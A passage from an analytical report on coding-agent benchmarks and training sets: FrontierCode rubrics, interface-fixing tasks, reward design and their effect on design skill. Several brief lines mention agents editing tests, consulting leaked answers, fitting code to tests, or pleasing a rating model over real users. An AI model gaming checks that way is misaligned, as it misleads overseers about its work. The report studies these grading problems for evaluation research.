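| The agent's own tests | Runs them on the old code, where they must fail | A test of CSV export fails before the feature exists |
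| Language-model review | Compares the change with a written criterion | The exporter reuses `format_number` |

Some criteria are blockers, meaning a maintainer would refuse to merge a change that failed any of them. Others, such as readability, only affect the score. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted total of the criteria it satisfies.

The last row of the table comes closest to grading design. FeatureBench gives two working solutions the same score even if one of them is a single 800-line function. A FrontierCode reviewer can penalize that function, but only if the maintainer wrote a criterion that covers it. To check that a rubric separates good work from bad, Lu and colleagues require its author to write four solutions that should earn clearly different scores.

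Running the agent's tests on the old code is a good check for bug fixes, because a test that passes there doesn't detect the bug. Like the fail-to-pass rule, this check is much weaker for new features, because any test that imports a missing function fails on the old code, however little it verifies. To find out whether the agent's tests can catch errors, a grader would also have to run them on a faulty version of the new feature.

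Scope checks can bring back the problem that test adaptation is meant to solve. If a maintainer allows changes only in the file that holds `Report`, an agent that puts its exporter in a new file fails, however well the adapter works. Each author writes a valid alternative solution, which may reveal that the restriction is too strict, but only if it uses a different file.

### The `LOG_WARNING` task

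The announcement's main example comes from jsonschema, a command-line tool written in C++. The agent has to move all the tool's warnings into one new function. The prompt gives the function's complete signature, `auto LOG_WARNING() -> std::ostream &`, and its file, `src/logger.h`, even though Cognition emphasizes open-ended tasks. Because the prompt fixes the function's name, parameters, return type and location, a test that called it would need no adapter. The prompt also requires the function to add the prefix `warning:` and print to standard error.

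What remains is to find every warning in the code and replace it properly. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently failed on warnings that run over several lines. This shortened version shows the difference:

```cpp
// What the rubric requires
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n"
              << "Second line\n";

// What Claude Opus 4.8 wrote
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n";
std::cerr << "Second line\n";
```

Both versions print the same text, because `std::cerr` is C++'s name for standard error. But if the maintainers later change `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, the second version will send the first line to the file and the rest to the screen. Preventing this is a good reason to have the function. No test of the current output could detect the problem, so reading the code clearly helps here.

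The mistake may not deserve a zero. The prompt tells the agent to use the function for every message of the form `warning: <message>`, and the later lines have no prefix, so a literal reader could conclude that only the first line needed changing. In a normal review, a single comment would lead to a quick fix, but this criterion is a blocker, so failing it results in a zero.

### Whose standards are these?

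Critics can reasonably object that such rubrics reward agreement with one maintainer. The Context's *FrontierCode* (2026), a commentary on the benchmark, argues that Cognition's reviews make subjective judgement more consistent and easier to trace, but not objective. A group of maintainers and Cognition researchers still decides what good code is.

METR's follow-up gives a rough idea of how much maintainers differ. Maintainers reviewed the agents' work mixed with 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68% of the human-written changes. Part of the disagreement may be because standards have since changed or because reviewers couldn't run the usual automatic checks. On average, the maintainers rated these changes as about 90% of the way to being mergeable, so they mostly disagreed about final details. The `LOG_WARNING` criterion concerns such a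 detail, and in FrontierCode a single one can decide the whole result.

The best argument for the rubrics is that contributors have to satisfy a project's maintainers. An agent that ignores the project's conventions creates work for someone else, even if another project would accept its code. FrontierCode also gives the agent written guidelines on testing and style, and the agent can learn from the existing code.

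That defence works only for standards the agent could infer. A preference that appears in neither the guidelines nor the code is as arbitrary as the name `get_annotation`, and enforcing it in a rubric produces the same kind of false negative as an overly strict test. Cognition could measure how often this happens by having a second maintainer of each project grade the same solutions independently. Criteria the two maintainers disagree on could still affect the score but shouldn't be blockers.

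### An 81% reduction in which errors?

Lu and colleagues make two different claims about FrontierCode's accuracy. Early in the announcement, they report an 81% lower false positive rate than SWE-bench Pro. Later, they report 81% fewer misclassifications than "other leading benchmarks", counting both false positives and false negatives.

In Datacurve's audit of SWE-bench Pro, the tests wrongly accepted 8.5% of attempts and wrongly rejected 24%. Cutting only the wrong acceptances by 81% would lower them to 1.6% but could leave all the wrong rejections in place. Cutting both kinds of error by 81% would lower the total from about 33% to about 6%. Only the second result would be evidence that test adaptation works, since its purpose is to prevent wrong rejections.

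Either way, the figure covers the whole grading process, so it can't show how much mutagent contributed. Better tests or stricter reviews could explain all of it. Outsiders also can't easily check the claim, because Cognition said at launch that it didn't plan to release the tasks. Keeping them private makes it harder for models to memorize the answers, but it also prevents the kind of independent audit that exposed the faults in SWE-bench Pro.

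Cognition also competes on its own benchmark. According to Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), its coding model SWE-2 scored 50.0% on the 100 hardest tasks of version 1.1, behind GPT-6 Astra at 53.3%. SWE-2 is a further-trained version of the open model Kimi K3, which it beat by 5.8 points on version 1.1 and by 6.2 points on the new tasks of version 2.0. This lead should have shrunk if Cognition had tuned SWE-2 to the older tasks, so the results are some evidence that it did not.

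### FrontierCode 2.0

The original FrontierCode was hard for the models of June 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Version 1.1 added a rule that a run scores zero if the agent consults a source that contains the answer, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had reached 54.6% on the 100-task set.

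Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released that month, keeps most of the grading methods but makes the tasks larger. The average reference solution changes 67% more files and 89% more lines than in version 1.1. The tasks also come from 55% more repositories and include security fixes and performance improvements.

In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, up from 60% in the first version. Reviewers often found unhandled edge cases in the merged code, and in one project an auditing agent found a security vulnerability. SWE-bench Pro, by contrast, treats the merged change as correct. The revisions should also make a memorized solution less useful, although the differences may be small.

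The new version puts more weight on what Cognition calls thoroughness, meaning requirements that the prompt doesn't state but the agent should infer from it and the existing code. For example, if a user reports that `export_csv` mishandles commas and a sibling function has the same bug, the agent should fix both. The git auditor similarly proposed that benchmarks leave obvious requirements unstated.

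| Model | Version 2.0 score | Version 1.1 score | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

Version 2.0 also has 43% more blockers, which could lower scores even if each one were no harder to meet. An agent with an independent 95% chance of meeting each blocker would meet all 10 about 60% of the time, but all 14 only 49% of the time. The drop between versions therefore can't be attributed entirely to larger or more difficult features.

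These scores also differ from the share of tasks solved, because a solution that clears every blocker can still lose points for style. A score of 45.5% means that Claude Opus 5.5 cleared all the blockers in at least 45.5% of its attempts, and probably more. The attempts that failed a blocker could include both broken features and working code that a maintainer would have sent back with one comment.

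## Training agents on tasks with fixed interfaces

An unfair test distorts a benchmark score, and when used in training it also changes the model. AI developers train coding agents with hidden tests in two main ways. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, the grader runs the tests, and the result determines a numerical reward. The training algorithm then makes the choices in high-reward attempts more likely. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate recorded attempts, often those of a stronger model, and developers can use the tests to choose which recordings to keep.

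### What the reward reinforces

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at the CSV task, and the hidden test also checks the quotation marks around "Oslo, Norway". Nine attempts produce correct CSV and earn a reward of 1, while one leaves out the quotation marks and earns 0. Many algorithms compare each reward with the average across the ten attempts.

If the task doesn't state the interface, perhaps two of the nine happen to write `export_csv` in `reports/export.py`, so the average is 0.2. If the task states it, all nine pass and the average is 0.9.

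| Attempts | Reward minus average, names withheld | Reward minus average, names stated |
|---|---|---|
| 2 correct, with the maintainer's design | +0.8 | +0.1 |
| 7 correct, with another design if free to choose | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| 1 with missing quotation marks | −0.2 | −0.9 |

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a feature without being told the names that the hidden tests use. Two attempts match those names, seven work but use different names, and one is broken. Training then discourages the seven working attempts as much as the broken one. If no attempt matches the maintainer's design, all ten score zero and the algorithm learns nothing from comparing them. A correct guess earns the same reward whether the model followed the project's conventions or memorized the project. Partial credit for each test passed doesn't solve the problem, because a failed import stops every test in the file.

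When the task states the names that the hidden tests use, agents are penalised for real mistakes in their code rather than for choosing different names. However, every attempt then has the same public interface, so the reward can't encourage a better one. It can still influence the internal design if poor structure leads to bugs.

### SWE-Playground: tests that allow no deviation

In *Training Versatile Coding Agents in Synthetic Environments*, Zhu, Gandhi and Neubig (2025) encountered this problem with tasks invented by language models. Their system, SWE-Playground, doesn't need existing repositories. A language model proposes a Python project, such as a clone of git, and divides it into tasks about the size of one pull request. One agent sets up the files and empty functions, another writes tests from a checklist, and a third writes the code.

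One project is a computer algebra system, a program that manipulates formulas. Its first task is to build a tree with nodes for variables, constants, operators and functions. A developer could write a single `Node` class with a field for the kind of node, or a separate class for each kind. The task description doesn't specify which, but the tests have to create nodes, so they depend on a particular design. The test-writing agent is also told to write strict tests without anticipating how the code will work.

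Zhu and colleagues let the coding agent read the test code because the tests offer "no tolerance for implementation deviations". The agent's instructions require it to write the code from the description and check it with its own tests before it reads the supplied tests and corrects its work. The pipeline restores the original test files before grading, in case the agent has edited them, but this doesn't stop the agent from writing code that merely fits the tests.

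The agent has this access in only one of the four kinds of task:

| Task | Recordings | Access to the tests | Source of the interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the next part of a project | 280 | After a first attempt | Empty functions and the tests |
| Fix a bug inserted into working code | 213 | The paper doesn't specify | The existing code |
| Write a test that exposes a bug | 183 | The pipeline removes the tests that reveal the bug | The existing code |
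| Fill in every function of a library | 28 | Tests don't grade the work | The remaining function definitions |

In the first group, a recording can include an independent design followed by changes to match the tests. A model that imitates the recording might learn something about design from the first draft. But Claude Sonnet 4 made the recordings, so the quality of its designs limits what the imitating model can learn, and nothing in the process compares one sound design with another.

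All the projects run from the command line, so tests of the finished program could accept any internal design. But early tasks build parts that no command uses yet, such as the expression tree, so command-line tests would have to wait until the agent had built enough of the program to run them.

Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of the open model Qwen2.5-Coder on all 704 recordings. They did no reinforcement learning.

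| Benchmark | 7B before | 7B after | 32B before | 32B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 1.8% | 17.0% | 7.0% | 31.2% |
| SWT-Bench Lite (writing tests that expose bugs) | 0.7% | 4.5% | 9.4% | 18.1% |
| Commit0 Lite | 5.2% | 8.5% | 6.6% | 10.4% |

These results are good for so few recordings. R2E-Gym, an earlier training set with about 3,300 recordings, brought the 7B model to 19.0% on SWE-bench Verified but didn't improve its SWT-Bench score.

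Training on the tasks with visible tests alone raised the 7B model to 8.6% on SWE-bench Verified. Training on the bug fixes alone raised it to 11.0%, and combining the two gave the same score. The model reached 17.0% only when Zhu and colleagues added the test-writing and library tasks. On Commit0, the visible-test tasks alone raised the model to 7.5%.

SWE-bench Verified consists mostly of bug fixes, SWT-Bench asks for tests of existing code, and Commit0 leaves the public definitions in place, so these benchmarks can't show whether the training improved or harmed interface design.

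### What other training sets disclose

| Training set | Size | Interface information | Training reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Dev | 14,000 tasks | Every function to fill in, with its file and description | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
| SWE-rebench V2, main set | 32,079 tasks | Issue text, with a separate list of interfaces the tests call | None |
| SWE-rebench V2, extra set | More than 120,000 tasks | A generated description that must not name files or functions | None |
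| FeatureBench | 3,825 environments | Import paths, signatures and descriptions | None |
| Zero2Repo | 17 tasks | Requirements and a public interface contract | None |

*SWE-Dev* (Du, Cai et al., 2025) leaves the model the least to design. It traces which functions a project's tests use and empties some or all of them. The average training task has about 200 missing lines across six functions. The prompt lists the empty functions and instructs the model to fill in only those, without changing any existing code structure.

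The reward is the share of tests passed. Du and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 2,000 of the tasks. The model wrote each answer in one attempt, without tools. Reinforcement learning raised its success rate on hard tasks from 6.7% to 12.3%, compared with 9.8% for fine-tuning on the same tasks. Fine-tuning on the larger training set reached 18.9%, so at this scale the amount of data mattered more than the training method.

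The outputs also became less varied during reinforcement learning. On easy tasks, the model's success rate rose from 25.7% to 28.3% with one attempt but fell slightly, from 33.4% to 32.7%, with three. Du and colleagues attribute the drop to reduced exploration. On hard tasks, success with three attempts nearly doubled, so the loss of variety didn't outweigh the improvement. In SWE-Dev, only the code inside the functions can vary. If the same narrowing occurred in training with unstated names, the model might settle on whichever interfaces happened to pass the tests.

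*SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich et al., 2026) collects bug fixes and features from 3,617 repositories in 20 programming languages. For each task in the main set, a language model lists the new or changed functions and classes that the tests call, with their signatures and a short description. Developers can choose whether to include this list in the prompt. The list omits constants, among other things, so a test that imports a new constant such as `DEFAULT_DELIMITER` could still reject a correct solution.

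The language model also labels likely faults in tasks, including "implicit naming" for tests that expect unstated names. GLM 4.7 solved 34% of a sample of clean tasks within three attempts, but only 6% of a sample with fault labels. The labels seem useful for removing bad training tasks. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of missing names, because the second sample also included tasks with other faults, such as vague descriptions.

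For the extra tasks, a language model writes the description from a pull request and its code. The rule against naming files and functions prevents it from giving away the solution, but also hides names the tests may rely on. A description of the CSV task could ask for CSV export but couldn't mention `export_csv`. Training on such descriptions alone risks penalizing sound designs, at least in tasks whose tests use new names.

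Badertdinov and colleagues checked the method on 509 pull requests from SWE-bench Pro. A language-model judge found extra implementation details in 23% of the descriptions and an explicit solution in 2.4%. The judge counted only details missing from SWE-bench Pro's own task text, which already includes much of the design.

FeatureBench's training pool comes from the same process as its 200 evaluation tasks, which Zhou and colleagues selected partly for having more than 100 missing lines. Many of the training environments probably require less missing code, so the stated signature may determine more of the solution.

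Zero2Repo leaves the internal architecture to the agent, but its 17 tasks are too few for much training. Yang and colleagues propose using its hidden tests as an all-or-nothing reward, but acknowledge that a repository that passes 387 of 388 tests would get the same zero as a run that never submits anything. They suggest adding rewards that distinguish the two, which would help the model learn to finish its work but wouldn't reward a better interface.

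### Does this training weaken design skill?

None of these five papers trains models with and without stated interfaces and compares their designs or their performance on looser requests. FeatureBench removed the interface only when testing trained models. Badertdinov and colleagues leave a simpler comparison, between training on filtered and unfiltered tasks, to future work. The idea that training on fixed interfaces weakens design skill is therefore a hypothesis.

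Some indirect evidence suggests that training on one kind of programming can weaken a model at another. Two earlier training sets, SWE-Gym and R2E-Gym, made the 32B model much better at fixing bugs but cut its SWT-Bench score from 9.4% to 3.3%. SWE-Playground's own 7B model fell from 17.6% to 14.2% on BigCodeBench, a set of short programming problems that a model solves without acting as an agent. Neither benchmark measures interface design, and the drops may partly reflect unfamiliar task formats. A model trained only to fill in given functions could likewise get worse at deciding which functions to write, or it could keep the design skill it already had.

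SWE-rebench V2 has most of the material for a direct test of how training with fixed interfaces affects interface design, because its interface lists are separate from the task descriptions. Researchers could train one copy of a model with the lists and another without them, using the same tasks and tests. A third copy could train without the lists but with tests that adapt to its designs. The original model and all three copies would then get short feature requests that specify no interface, and developers could try to use and extend the resulting code without knowing which model wrote it. If the first copy designed worse interfaces than the original model, that would be evidence of harm. If it did equally well, the training would only have failed to improve this skill.

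Developers often work to fixed interfaces, so following one is a skill worth training. In the 500 model samples that Du and colleagues examined, the most common error was leaving out a required function, even though the prompt listed them all. Those models are now old, but the result shows that models can learn something even from fill-in-the-blank tasks. Stating the interface also makes the reward more reliable, which matters because training repeats any grading error many times.

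Agents can also learn design skills in other ways. Before this stage, models learn from large amounts of human code, which contains many interfaces that developers have chosen and revised. Fine-tuning can add recordings of good design work, and reinforcement learning can use tasks that leave the interface open. Adapting the tests, as FrontierCode does, would let all three CSV designs earn the reward. But an adapter that sometimes added missing quotation marks would do more damage in training than in a benchmark, because the model could learn to leave them out. A language model that rates the design could reward a better interface directly, although the agent might learn to write interfaces that the rater scores highly instead of ones that developers find easy to use.

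For tasks with ordinary hidden tests, stating the interface is better because withholding the names penalizes good designs that use different ones. But a model trained only on tasks with stated interfaces gets no practice at designing them, which it will often have to do in real work. SWE-Playground's best results came from mixing several kinds of task, so adding some in which the agent chooses the interface seems worth trying, even if their rewards are less reliable.
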